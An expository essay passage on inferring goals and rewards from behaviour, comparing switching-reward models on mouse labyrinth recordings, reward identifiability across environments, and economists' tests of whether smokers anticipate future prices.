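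The gridworld that Sheng and colleagues used to test PRISM gives a less reassuring result. The agent's two goals are opposite corners of the grid, and it becomes more likely to switch between them as it meets barriers. The probability of switching is min(0.15c, 0.9), where the frustration counter c counts the barriers since the last switch. The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories and compared PRISM with several other methods, including the memoryless chain of Zhu and colleagues.

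PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood. The memoryless chain came close, even though it cannot represent the counter. The table shows how far each method's recovered values were from the true ones, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Error when heading for the goal | Error after abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Memoryless chain | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

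PRISM does better than the chain on both goals, but not by much. The gap of 0.52 in the last column is only slightly larger than the typical variation of about 0.4 between test folds for each method. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest error under both goals, but the single-reward method did better while the agent was heading for its goal. This may be because the agent starts out heading for the goal, so a single reward mostly describes that part of its behaviour. The single-reward method did worst of the three after the agent gave up.

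Likelihood barely distinguishes the models here because most steps contain no switch, and on those steps models with and without the counter can make nearly the same prediction. Suppose the observer could see every switch, and start with a model that assigns a 34% chance of switching at every barrier, the best constant figure. Adding the exact count would improve the log-probability by only about 0.23 per switch, or less than 0.005 per step if the agent switched once every 50 steps. The memoryless chain should do somewhat worse than the constant model, since it also leaves out where the barriers are, but a model can evidently omit the cause of the switching and still score well.

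The likelihood comparison may also overstate PRISM's performance, because its network's input at each step includes that step's action. This problem doesn't affect the errors in value.

Sheng and colleagues describe the switching as strictly non-Markovian. This is true if the state is only the agent's position, but adding the mode and the counter makes the process Markovian. The chance of switching stops rising at six barriers, so the counter needs only seven values, from 0 to "6 or more". With 25 positions and two modes, that makes 350 states. The observer can't read the counter off the record, because the counter resets at switches the observer doesn't see. A model of those 350 states would have to infer the counter and the mode together, but it wouldn't need a recurrent network and would explicitly represent frustration as the cause of the change.

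### An order of work

These tests address different questions, and the easier ones can prevent mistakes in the more demanding ones. A researcher with a record of someone's behaviour could proceed as follows.

1. Separate the people. Fit each person's baseline first, then shuffle the order of her choices in comparable situations. If the original order is no more predictable than the shuffled one, a fixed taste with some noise is enough and there is no change of goal to explain.

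2. Test whether history still helps to predict her actions given the recorded state. If it does, add variables that are easy to measure, such as the time of day, the time since her last drink or what she is carrying, and repeat the test after each one. Keep some of the data aside, since a variable found by trying twenty may be a coincidence.

3. Search the record for outside pushes, such as a price cut, a closed corridor or a colleague who took her cup. Compare what she did after a pushed event with what she did after the same event when she chose it herself. If there are no pushes, create some at random, because an experimenter who acts only when the person seems bored will confuse the push with the boredom.

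4. Check her beliefs before fitting rewards. If telling her where the newspaper is makes her change direction, the model needs a belief state, whatever else it contains.

5. Fit the remaining accounts to the same data with the same recorded variables, including a fixed reward with planning over the richer state as well as a switching reward. Estimate the starting mode or node instead of assuming it. Every model must commit to its forecast before it sees the action, and the data used to choose the number of modes or the best random start must not supply the final score. It also helps to report the score separately for the steps around apparent switches, where the models are most likely to disagree.

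6. Simulate a dataset of the same size from each fitted model, and fit all the models to each of these datasets. If the switching model wins even when the simulated agent had one fixed reward, its win on the real data means little. If each model wins on its own data by a margin similar to the one in the real record, the comparison is worth taking seriously.

7. If two accounts still tie, report both, and look for a change to the environment about which they disagree.

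## What do the rival models say about the same mice?

Researchers have tested most of the switching models on one set of recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth, and they have fitted a reward machine to the same mice. Any disagreement between the results must therefore come from how the researchers prepared the data, what they assumed or how they scored the fit.

### A night in the labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a maze and left the animal alone for seven hours. The maze is a tree of corridors with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, which makes 127 nodes. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day. They had food in the cage, but their only water came from a port at one dead end. When a mouse poked the port with its nose, the port released a drop of about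 30 microlitres and then gave nothing for 90 seconds. Another ten mice had water in the cage, and their port was off. The researchers excluded one of these because it barely entered the maze.

All ten thirsty mice found the port in less than 2,000 seconds. The shortest route to it from the entrance takes six steps, and after about ten drops the mice could usually reach it efficiently. They rarely waited for the port to refill. About 90% of the time, a mouse that had just drunk went off to explore. The thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and the other mice spent 95%.

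The later models use the node sequence, which lists the nodes in the order the mouse reached them but doesn't show when it reached them or which visits to the port produced water. The sequence therefore leaves out thirst and the time since the last drink. But the experimenters recorded both, or nearly so, by logging when each mouse reached each node and received each drop. They also published the data behind their figures.

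### Five models and three ways of cutting the data

| Model | Data | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Similar paths, grouped beforehand, of about 20 steps | Weights on goal maps drift over time | Water, home and explore |
| Memoryless chain | Paths of about 20 steps; later, 238 sequences of 500 | The next mode depends only on the present one | On long sequences, many rapid switches |
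| SWIRL | 238 sequences of 500 steps | Switching depends on position, and rewards on the last two positions | Water, home and explore |
| PRISM | The same 238 sequences | A network summarises the history and weights the modes | Water, home and explore |
| Reward machine | 200 sequences of 22 steps | One fixed reward with a node for each stage | Two nodes |

The result for dynamic IRL comes from Sheng and colleagues' description. Ke and colleagues ran Zhu and colleagues' memoryless chain on the long sequences. In the example they show, some of its "water" segments never reach the port. The version of SWIRL that uses only the current position has the same problem.

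The length of the sequences limits what a model can find. The mice averaged about 15,000 steps in the night and spent 46% of it in the maze, so each step took about three quarters of a second and a sequence of 22 steps lasts about 17 seconds. The port gives at most one drop every 90 seconds, so a sequence this short will hardly ever include two drinks. It can show a mouse going to the port and then doing something else, which two nodes are enough to represent, but not the mouse getting thirsty again. A sequence of 500 steps covers about six minutes in the maze, long enough for several drinks.

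The models also differ in their assumptions about foresight. The switching models assume the mouse doesn't anticipate changes in its rewards, while a reward machine with fitted rewards assumes it plans for them. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, which also fits mice in a maze, makes the same assumption as the switching models. It recovers the reward at each moment using future values based on that moment's weights, as if the mouse's present goals would last.

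### How much of the history is about water?

In SWIRL's water mode, reaching the port earns a high reward wherever the mouse came from. In explore mode the reward depends on the previous position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.4 for staying there. Ke and colleagues consider this sensible because a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying.

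The difference between leaving and staying may be less informative than it looks. Rosenberg and colleagues' node sequence gains an entry only when the mouse reaches a different node, so it never contains a stay, however long the mouse lingers. The four actions in Ke and colleagues' labyrinth are all moves into or out of the maze along a left or right branch. If Ke and colleagues used the node sequence unchanged, the mice in their data left the port after every visit, as they left every other dead end. A model should then rate leaving above staying at all 64 dead ends, with or without water. Comparing the port with its neighbouring dead end would show how much of the difference is due to the water.

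SWIRL predicted the mice better when its memory covered three or four positions instead of two, though the modes it found hardly changed. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on its recent path. But Rosenberg and colleagues had already found a similar span without using rewards. When they predicted each turn of an exploring mouse from the nodes it had visited, its present position and about three earlier ones carried most of the information.

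Part of this seems to be habit. At a junction, mice prefer to keep going rather than turn back, and they tend to alternate left and right turns. A model with only four such turning biases improves on random guessing by about a third as much as the best history model does. The biases were nearly identical in thirsty and sated mice, so they probably have little to do with water. A window of four positions also covers only three steps, or a little over two seconds, which is far too short to represent a 90-second wait.

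### Does PRISM really predict better?

Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step for PRISM, against −0.73 for SWIRL with two remembered positions. Over 500 steps, that difference would make the recorded actions about 10¹⁷ times as probable under PRISM as under SWIRL.

SWIRL's score measures a real forecast, because its mode probabilities depend only on earlier positions and actions, while PRISM's network also uses the current action. Sheng and colleagues don't give a formula for PRISM's test score. If they combine the weights with each mode's policy, as they do in training, the score uses the action it is supposed to predict.

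This effect could easily be larger than the reported advantage. Suppose that at some junction each of three modes favours a different exit with a probability of 0.7 and gives the other two 0.15 each. A forecaster that doesn't know the mode gives every exit a probability of a third, for a log-likelihood of −1.10. A network that reads the action and picks the matching mode gets −0.36, a gain of 0.74, which is about nine times the gap between PRISM and SWIRL. Training also pushes the network to do this, because its targets are mode probabilities that depend on the action. PRISM's penalty on rapid changes of weight should reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

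We can use the earlier reward-free predictions for a rough check. For thirsty mice that were exploring, the best model of Rosenberg and colleagues left 1.22 bits of uncertainty at each junction, which is a log-likelihood of −0.84 in natural logarithms. About one step in six starts from a dead end, where only one move is possible, so the average over all exploring steps is about −0.70. The mice spent the other 16% of their time on direct runs to the water or the exit. If we treat every step of those runs as perfectly predictable, the average rises to about −0.59.

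| Model | Log-likelihood per step |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the possible moves (rough estimate) | −0.92 |
| One reward on position | −0.87 |
| SWIRL, three modes, two positions | −0.73 |
| PRISM, three modes | −0.65 |
| Reward-free history model, with all direct runs known in advance (rough estimate) | −0.59 |
| PRISM, six modes | −0.52 |

A forecast made without seeing the action could match PRISM's score with three modes. PRISM's score with six modes is better than that of a model that knows in advance when every direct run will happen. A network with a longer memory could achieve this, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that positions further back added little. So it seems more likely that PRISM's scores benefit from access to the action. The calculation is rough because it treats shares of time as shares of steps, and because the two studies didn't score exactly the same steps.

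There is also some evidence in PRISM's favor. Sheng and colleagues tried a version in which each mode depends on the previous mode and the previous observation. They say its log-likelihood was comparable, though they give no figures. If they scored that version as a forecast, much of PRISM's advantage could be real. In one of their tables, a transformer network with three modes had the same access to the actions but scored −0.87, no better than a single reward, so that access doesn't always improve the score.

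One could settle this by giving the network the previous action instead of the present one and scoring it again. The comparison should also include SWIRL with four remembered positions, which fits these mice better than the version PRISM beat.

### The missing competitor

Neither Ke and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues compared their switching models with a single fixed reward that depends on thirst or a timer. The single rewards they tested depend on position and action, and are a weak baseline because, by the rough estimate above, they barely beat choosing at random. A fixed reward with a suitable extra variable might do much better. The reward machine does use a fixed reward with a richer state, but its short sequences make its fit hard to compare with the others.

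The missing model would be quite small. A timer that counts in ten-second steps until the port is ready again needs ten values, which gives 1,270 states when combined with the 127 positions. Adding five levels of thirst gives 6,350 states, well below the 16,129 that SWIRL has when each state is a pair of positions. The number of drops and the time since the start of the night would give a reasonable estimate of thirst.

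Such a model might not outperform its rivals. Late in the night, many of the mice's fast runs to the port earned no water because the port was still in its 90-second pause. A planner with an exact timer wouldn't make those runs for water, but a mouse unsure how long to wait might. To represent such a mouse, the model would need beliefs about the port as well as a timer.

Adding a growing need for every mode would not help either. If hunger or tiredness built up during a visit to the maze and sent the mouse home, the mouse should become more likely to leave the longer it stayed. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the rate of leaving was almost constant, as a memoryless switch predicts. They also considered whether mice have a drive to explore that exploring satisfies. Such a drive should be weakest just after a visit, but the mice were most likely to go back into the maze within the first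 minute of returning to the cage. Thirst is a better candidate for a homeostatic reward than a need to go home or a drive to explore.

Another rival explanation is learning. In at least five of the ten thirsty mice, performance improved suddenly. One mouse began collecting water five times as often at 1,380 seconds, and making long direct runs to the port five times as often at 2,070 seconds. A thirsty mouse that doesn't yet know the way can look just like one that wants to explore. The share of time the thirsty mice spent exploring fell from 92% to 75% over the night, and some of that drop may have come from knowing the maze better rather than from a change in what they wanted.

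Because the mice learned the route to water within the first hour, Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally. This assumption is reasonable for the later hours but not for the first, when they were still learning. Fitting the models only to the later hours would show whether the modes depend on the first hour.

### Mice in an empty arena

Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an open arena with no water or other explicit reward. Software had divided the video into short behaviours such as sniffing and grooming. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common behaviours and merged consecutive repeats into one entry, which left 159 sequences of 300 entries each. The state was the current behaviour and the action was the next one.

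All four versions of SWIRL predicted these mice better than hidden Markov models that use no rewards. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps explain the behaviour. But in this setting SWIRL's simplest version has the same form as one of the models it beat. Its advantage probably comes from how the fitting restricts the possible policies, which can improve predictions whether or not the mice are pursuing rewards.

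Unlike in the labyrinth, the fit got worse when the reward also depended on the previous behaviour. Ke and colleagues suspect their preprocessing, which merged repeats. One entry may therefore stand for a moment of sniffing and the next for a long pause, so "the previous step" no longer means a fixed amount of time. They also suggest the result shows that the behaviour has no long-term dependence on history. But if the preprocessing blurred the timing, we can learn little about the mice from the worse fit. The model may also have overfitted, since remembering one more behaviour increases the number of states from 9 to as many as 81. Refitting the models with the repeats left in would help to distinguish these explanations.

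The labyrinth data include no measurements from inside the animal, but in the arena the original experimenters recorded dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, in part of the brain. In two of the five fitted modes, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine levels. This gives those two reward maps some independent support, but even the higher correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

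Modes that favour pausing became more common as the session went on, and the earlier study of these mice also found that they slowed down. Elapsed time is easy to record, so a model with one fixed reward that depends on it would be an obvious alternative here too.

### What would decide between them?

The agreement on water, home and explore is good evidence that the mice make purposeful runs to two places and spend most of the rest of their time wandering. SWIRL produced this division without being given the location of the port or the exit, which is impressive. But Rosenberg and colleagues had already divided the behaviour in the same way, by counting direct paths to the port, direct paths to the exit and everything else. The later results aren't independent of each other, since Sheng and colleagues used the same sequences as Ke and colleagues and chose three modes partly to allow a comparison.

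The use of three modes is also partly a choice. SWIRL's fit levelled off only after four modes, and the fourth split exploring into two similar maps. PRISM's score was still rising at six modes. A planner with one fixed reward could also produce the same three patterns if that reward were higher for water when thirsty, food when hungry and new places at other times.

The existing recordings contain a natural experiment that could help distinguish the models. Suppose one mouse reaches the port 85 seconds after its last drop and another reaches it after 95 seconds. Their choices are almost the same and their node sequences may look alike, but only the second mouse gets water. If reaching the port is enough to change the mode, both mice should behave the same way afterwards. If thirst matters, the first mouse should come back sooner. The comparison needs only the recorded times, though few visits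 may fall so close to the limit.

A difference wouldn't prove that thirst was the cause, because the first mouse has also learned that the port isn't ready. An experimenter could separate the two by giving mice water in the cage at random times, which changes their thirst but not what they know about the port. If the mice then put off their next visit, the model should include thirst.

To test whether the mouse also plans for its thirst, experimenters could close the port for a long period at the same time every night. A mouse that plans should learn to visit the port more promptly in the hour before it closes.

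Rosenberg and colleagues mention a further experiment in which mice learned to visit three ports in the right order. The ports give water in a fixed cycle, so the researchers know that getting water depends on the order of visits. If a switching model fitted these mice as well as a three-node reward machine did, the switching model's success in the original maze would be weak evidence for three separate rewards.

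Mazes that experimenters can rearrange would test the planning assumption more directly. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used one in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. Their mice learned a complex route within a few rewards and generalised to similar problems. Computer models of the mice suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, as the animals learned the maze's layout. This makes it more plausible that mice can plan a route, but not that they plan for goals they don't yet have.

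## Which account predicts behaviour in a new situation?

Two models can fit a worker's recorded mornings equally well but predict different behaviour after someone rearranges the office. Observing what she does after the right rearrangement can therefore show which model predicts her behaviour better.

### Moving the desk

Suppose two coffee machines, A and B, are each 3 steps from the junction. The worker's desk is 2 steps from machine A and 6 steps from machine B. Coffee is worth 1 to her, sitting down afterwards is worth another 1, and γ is 0.9. If she anticipates that she will want to sit down, the two routes are worth

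- machine A: 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.32
- machine B: 0.9³ + 0.9⁹ = 1.12

With a noise scale of 0.2 (a softmax sensitivity of 5), the Boltzmann formula gives her a 73% chance of choosing A. If she plans for coffee alone, the machines are equally good and she chooses each half the time.

A switching model without foresight can fit her choosing A on 73% of mornings if A's coffee is worth 1.28 and B's is worth 1, so an observer can't take that figure as proof of foresight. Those values are plausible because A may simply make better coffee, and the observer can't check them while the furniture stays in place.

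Now suppose the company moves things around so that the desk is 6 steps from A and 2 steps from B.

| Model | Chooses A, old layout | Chooses A, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipates wanting to sit down | 73% | 27% |
| Plans for coffee alone, coffee equally good | 50% | 50% |
| Plans for coffee alone, A's coffee worth 1.28 | 73% | 73% |

If she chooses B on 7 of the next 10 mornings, those choices are 58 times as probable under the anticipating model as under the switching model, although the two models had previously matched exactly.

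She might have both a taste for A's coffee and some foresight. Under the Boltzmann formula, taste and foresight each add a term to the log-odds of choosing A, and moving the desk reverses the sign of only the foresight term. The average of the log-odds in the two layouts therefore measures her taste, and half the difference measures her foresight. If she chose A 73% of the time before the move and 50% afterwards, the log-odds would be about 1 and 0, so taste and foresight would each contribute about 0.5. She would like A's coffee slightly better, and give the desk about half the weight that a full planner would.

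The timing of the change matters too. A worker who repeats whatever has worked well would begin at 73% in the new layout and drift towards 27% as she got used to it, even without planning. A worker who plans should change on the first morning after she learns where the desk is. The observer should tell her about the move and record her first few choices separately.

### A free cup and a longer corridor

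Moving the desk tests whether she plans beyond the point where her goal changes, but not what causes the change. To test the cause, we can return to the simpler office, with one coffee machine 3 steps to the left of the junction and the desk to the right, and try two other interventions.

In one situation, a colleague hands her a full cup when she first reaches the junction. The reward machine in the table below does not change state until she visits the coffee machine. A reward machine that responded to the event "has picked up a cup" would make the same prediction here as a reward that depends on whether she is holding coffee.

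In the other, builders lengthen the corridor between the coffee machine and the junction from 3 steps to 6, and the observer watches what she does on the way back.

| What her goal depends on | Handed a cup at the junction | Returning along the longer corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she is holding coffee | Turns right | Turns right |
| Whether she has visited the coffee machine (reward machine) | Turns left | Turns right |
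| Whether the coffee machine is among her last four positions (window memory) | Turns left | Turns left, back towards the machine |
| A mode that changes at random | Turns left | Usually turns right, but more often without coffee |

In the window-memory row, four positions were just enough to include the coffee machine in the old corridor. In the new corridor, the machine is no longer in the window when she reaches the junction, so she behaves as if she'd had no coffee. The window still shows which direction she came from, and a reward could be fitted to use that clue. If someone kept her talking at the junction for a minute, her last four positions would all be the junction, which would remove the clue.

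The random mode also predicts that she will give up more often on the outward journey when the walk is longer. If she has a 10% chance of losing interest at each step, moving the coffee machine from 3 steps away to 6 cuts the share of mornings on which she reaches it from 73% to 53%. None of the other accounts in the table predicts this effect unless the coffee is barely worth the walk.

An observer needs the cup and the corridor to find out what her goal depends on. Neither intervention tests whether she plans for it, so the observer also needs the desk.

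### When does an inferred reward transfer?

Economists often infer rewards to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has seen. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data can't directly show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on inferring the right preferences, and many different preferences can fit behaviour under a single tax regime.

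A second environment can help, as the office with only two positions shows. The worker there chose her desk 80% of the time, and she might either like being there or hate walking there and love leaving. Suppose the door between the two positions sticks, so that half of her attempts to walk through it fail. She will still choose her desk 80% of the time if she likes being there, but only 64% of the time if she hates the walk and loves leaving. About 25 visits to each position would be enough to see the difference.

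*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for two environments to determine the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour. A single environment leaves one free number per state. Two environments leave two per state, but both must imply the same reward for every state and action, which gives a set of linear equations. The reward is known up to a constant if those equations leave only one number undetermined. With |S| states, this happens exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1. In the office with the sticking door, there are four equations in four unknowns and the rank is 3, as required.

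The condition is easy to meet in principle. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair met it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to learn a perfectly optimal agent's reward. The reward's additive constant and unit of measurement remain unknown, but Amin and Singh regard these as a matter of how one writes the reward down.

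This is harder with real data. If the door sticks only 1% of the time, the rank is still 3, but the worker who hates the walk now chooses her desk 79.9% of the time, and distinguishing that from 80% would take roughly 300,000 visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which an observer infers the opposite of the true reward. An agent wants to be in one of two states, but in both observed environments its actions barely affect where it goes. It therefore acts almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions do affect movement between the states, an agent trained on the inferred reward leaves the state the original agent wanted whenever it can.

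They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle that measures how much two environments differ in the respects that matter for inferring rewards. Observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments guarantees a reward that works approximately in any environment, while observing it in only one guarantees this just for environments much like the original. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guaranteed error about four times as large. The guarantee is also loose, because for Boltzmann agents its constant grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. In simulated gridworlds, though, rewards inferred under north and east winds transferred better to a south wind when the winds were strong enough to make the environments substantially different, as predicted.

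*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) makes the same point about firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do: "Identified is not the same as measured." In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation in the rivals' behaviour means that about a hundred times as much data is needed for the same precision.

### What a new building can't reveal

Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state variable that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. The worker may love sunny mornings, but because she can't make the sun shine, this preference never affects her choices. The same holds for a mode that changes at random. Even if she plans ahead, nothing she does in any building shows whether she is happier in coffee mode or in desk mode. This makes no difference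 to predictions until someone finds a way for her to choose her mode, and then the old records won't help predict her choice.

Memory causes a similar problem. An earlier example compared a worker who likes delivering coffee to her desk with one who likes getting coffee but dislikes carrying it. They behave identically in the original office and would do so in any other layout, because the same events change the reward machine's node everywhere. A colleague could tell them apart by offering to take the cup from each of them. The worker who likes delivering coffee would refuse, and the one who dislikes carrying it would accept. Liu and Lin note a related ambiguity when the state includes past actions, and this ambiguity remains no matter how many rival strategies the observer sees.

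Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new situation does not require full knowledge of its reward. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards inferred from two environments predict behaviour correctly in a third exactly when watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a gridworld with a randomly changing wind, where the reward can never be fully identified. After they had observed four agents, each facing different odds for the wind's direction, observing a fifth did not narrow down the reward any further, and the inferred reward produced the right policy under new odds.

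Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments an observer should choose to watch an agent in. They split the error in a new environment into a part that shrinks as the observer collects more data and a part that doesn't, which comes from features of the new environment that none of the old ones tested. If the worker's desk were 2 steps from machine A and 6 from machine B in a hundred offices, watching her in all of them would do little to help predict the effect of moving it.

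They simulated 100 recorded trajectories from a choice of ten environments, then measured the loss in the worst of 1,000 new ones:

| Method | Ten environments that all differ about equally | Ten environments with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Copy actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Infer a reward from all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
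| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

An inferred reward is supposed to travel better than a copied policy, but with only one environment it did worse. The advantage appeared when the observer had several environments, and choosing them well mattered most when some were nearly redundant. (The theoretical guarantee covers a more cautious version, which tries every environment in turn before it starts choosing. That version scored 2.9 and 13.6.)

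Among random mazes, the method often chose ones where walls blocked every goal. With no goal within reach, the agent wandered evenly over the open squares, so the observer could infer that it cared equally about all those squares. A morning when the coffee machine is broken and the worker can't get to her desk might be informative for the same reason.

All these results assume that the agent has one fixed reward and plans with it. Observing the agent in several environments can reveal when this assumption fails. Suppose a non-anticipating worker chooses each machine half the time in both layouts and always walks to her desk after coffee. A planner who cared enough about her desk to go there every time should prefer whichever machine is nearer to it. A taste for one machine could cancel this preference in one layout, but it would strengthen the preference in the other. If no single reward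 fits both layouts, the observer should revise the assumption of a fixed reward, the assumption of planning or the choice of state, rather than just observe more mornings.

### Do smokers plan for future prices?

Economists have studied whether smokers anticipate their later wants. Most early models treated addiction as a habit, in which past smoking makes present smoking more attractive. In 1988 Becker and Murphy proposed that addicts also look ahead. In their model of "rational addiction", a smoker has stable preferences and knows that each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more appealing and lowers her wellbeing in the long run.

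The two models predict different responses to an expected price rise. If a smoker who looks ahead knows cigarettes will cost more next year, she expects to smoke less then, so building up the habit now is less worthwhile and she cuts down today. A smoker with a habit but no foresight doesn't cut down until the price rises. Like the desk, the future price matters today only to someone who plans for what she will want later.

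Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this effect in annual cigarette sales per person in American states from 1955 to 1985. The standard equation for such a test is

Cₜ = θCₜ₋₁ + γθCₜ₊₁ − kPₜ

where C is consumption, P is the price, θ measures the strength of the habit and k the response to price. Without foresight, the term for next year's consumption would be zero. Because unmeasured influences on smoking can persist from year to year, they used prices in other years to isolate the part of past and future consumption that prices explain.

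In an earlier version, Becker and colleagues (1990) estimated that a 10% price rise lasting one year reduces smoking by 3% in that year, by about 0.7% in the year before and by 1.5% in the year after. They found that a permanent 10% rise reduces smoking by 4% at first and by 7.5% eventually.

The 0.7% is the evidence of foresight, but it is quite small. Solving the equation shows that the effect on the year before equals γ times the effect on the year after, so these estimates imply a γ of 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. Even taken at face value, this means smokers give next year less than half the weight they give this year.

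Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), doubted that people could have known the future prices. Legislators had enacted only 8 of the 160 changes to state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. The data also recorded sales to retailers, which could rise before a tax increase if people stocked up. And if taxes tended to rise in states where smoking was already falling, higher taxes next year would be associated with less smoking this year even if nobody looked ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, or analysed changes instead of levels, higher taxes next year were instead associated with more smoking this year.

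They then designed a better test, using the time between when a state enacted a tax increase and when it took effect. For 68 of the increases, this was at least a full month. They got monthly data on smoking from American birth records, which since 1989 have included, in most states, whether the mother smoked and how much. Smoking fell after a tax increase was enacted but before it took effect. This test is much closer to moving the desk, because the change was public and hadn't yet affected the price.

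It still isn't a clean experiment. *Price Isn't Everything* examines similar data on pregnant women's smoking around changes in state taxes, and objects that other influences can change along with the tax. For example, a legislature's debate over a cigarette tax may put the dangers of smoking in the news, and a woman who quits because of the news is not responding to a future price. Pregnant women also have reasons to quit that most smokers don't.

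Even if smokers do look ahead, they may not carry out their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers respond to future prices but always give extra weight to the present, so they keep intending to quit and failing. Its predictions about prices are so similar to those of rational addiction that the data couldn't distinguish the two models. They lead to very different taxes, because in the second model smokers also harm themselves in ways they would like to avoid. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that this raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

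A different intervention, offering smokers a device that only takes away options, such as a deposit they lose if they smoke, could separate the two accounts. A smoker who knows that she will break her plans might pay for the device, while one who always follows her plans would gain nothing from it. Gruber and Köszegi cite smokers' demand for such devices as evidence for their model.

### Addicted to milk

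In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to ordinary foods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. Hardly anyone drinks less milk today to avoid an expensive habit next year, so the test must be able to give a positive result without foresight.

The simplest candidate is persistence. Suppose milk consumption drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one year and the next, and no one looks ahead. Next year's consumption will still help predict this year's, because both reflect the same drift. A regression of this year's consumption on the years before and after would give each a coefficient of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. In the rational-addiction equation, these coefficients would imply a strong habit and perfectly patient consumers.

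Using prices to isolate part of the variation is meant to solve this problem, but it requires that prices don't respond to demand. Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that false positives were likely even when only a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. High persistence, using more price variables than the equation needs, and some common restrictions on the estimates also made false positives likely. Auld and Grootendorst attribute this to aggregate data, the kind that Becker and colleagues had used for cigarettes.

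The milk result means that a positive result from this test is only weak evidence that smokers consider the future, because people with no foresight could easily have produced it. The milk result doesn't show that smokers ignore the future. The problem may be more with the equation than with the theory. With an equation that relates consumption to prices and only the previous year's consumption, which the theory also allows, cigarettes still look rationally addictive but milk doesn't. Gruber and Köszegi's comparison of enactment dates doesn't use either equation, so the milk objection doesn't apply to it directly.

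A test of foresight therefore needs a control in which foresight should make no difference. In the office, the observer could move a desk that the worker never uses. If she then also changes which coffee machine she uses, she is probably reacting to the upheaval rather than to the longer walk.

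## What may be concluded about what a person values?

Even if we could predict perfectly when a smoker will light a cigarette, we still wouldn't know whether anyone should help her smoke. Suppose that in the morning she rates that evening's cigarette at −4 compared with not smoking, but in the evening she rates it at +3. She smokes on about 95% of evenings unless someone intervenes. An AI assistant could remove her cigarettes at noon.

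One model of her makes craving part of the state, with a fixed reward of +3 for smoking while she craves a cigarette. If that reward counts, the assistant should leave the cigarettes alone. Another model gives her a morning reward and an evening reward, and the assistant uses the morning reward to evaluate the whole day. Smoking then scores −4, so the assistant should remove the pack. The assistant could also take a weighted average of the two rewards. If the weights are proportional to time, and she spends two hours in her morning frame of mind for every hour of craving, smoking scores (2 × (−4) + 3)/3, or about −1.67, and the assistant should again remove the pack. It should leave the pack only if the morning reward's weight is below 3/7, or about 43%.

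Her behaviour is the same in all three cases. The advice differs because it depends on how the observer represents her and combines the rewards, and the record of her behaviour doesn't determine either.

Averaging also requires both ratings to be on the same scale. Under the Boltzmann formula, an observer who sees her smoke on 95% of evenings can infer only that her evening rating is about three times the noise scale. If her evening choices are three times as noisy as the observer assumed, the same behaviour implies a rating of +9. The average is then +0.33, so the assistant should leave the cigarettes after all.

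### The case for stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would look for an explanation in which the smoker's tastes never changed. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They defend this assumption on practical grounds, because it makes economists keep looking for differences in prices, incomes and experience instead of stopping at a change in taste. They accept that nobody can prove the assumption directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

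In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they want, rather than wanting goods for their own sake. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each further hour produces more of the appreciation she always wanted. She therefore listens more, even though her taste for appreciation hasn't changed.

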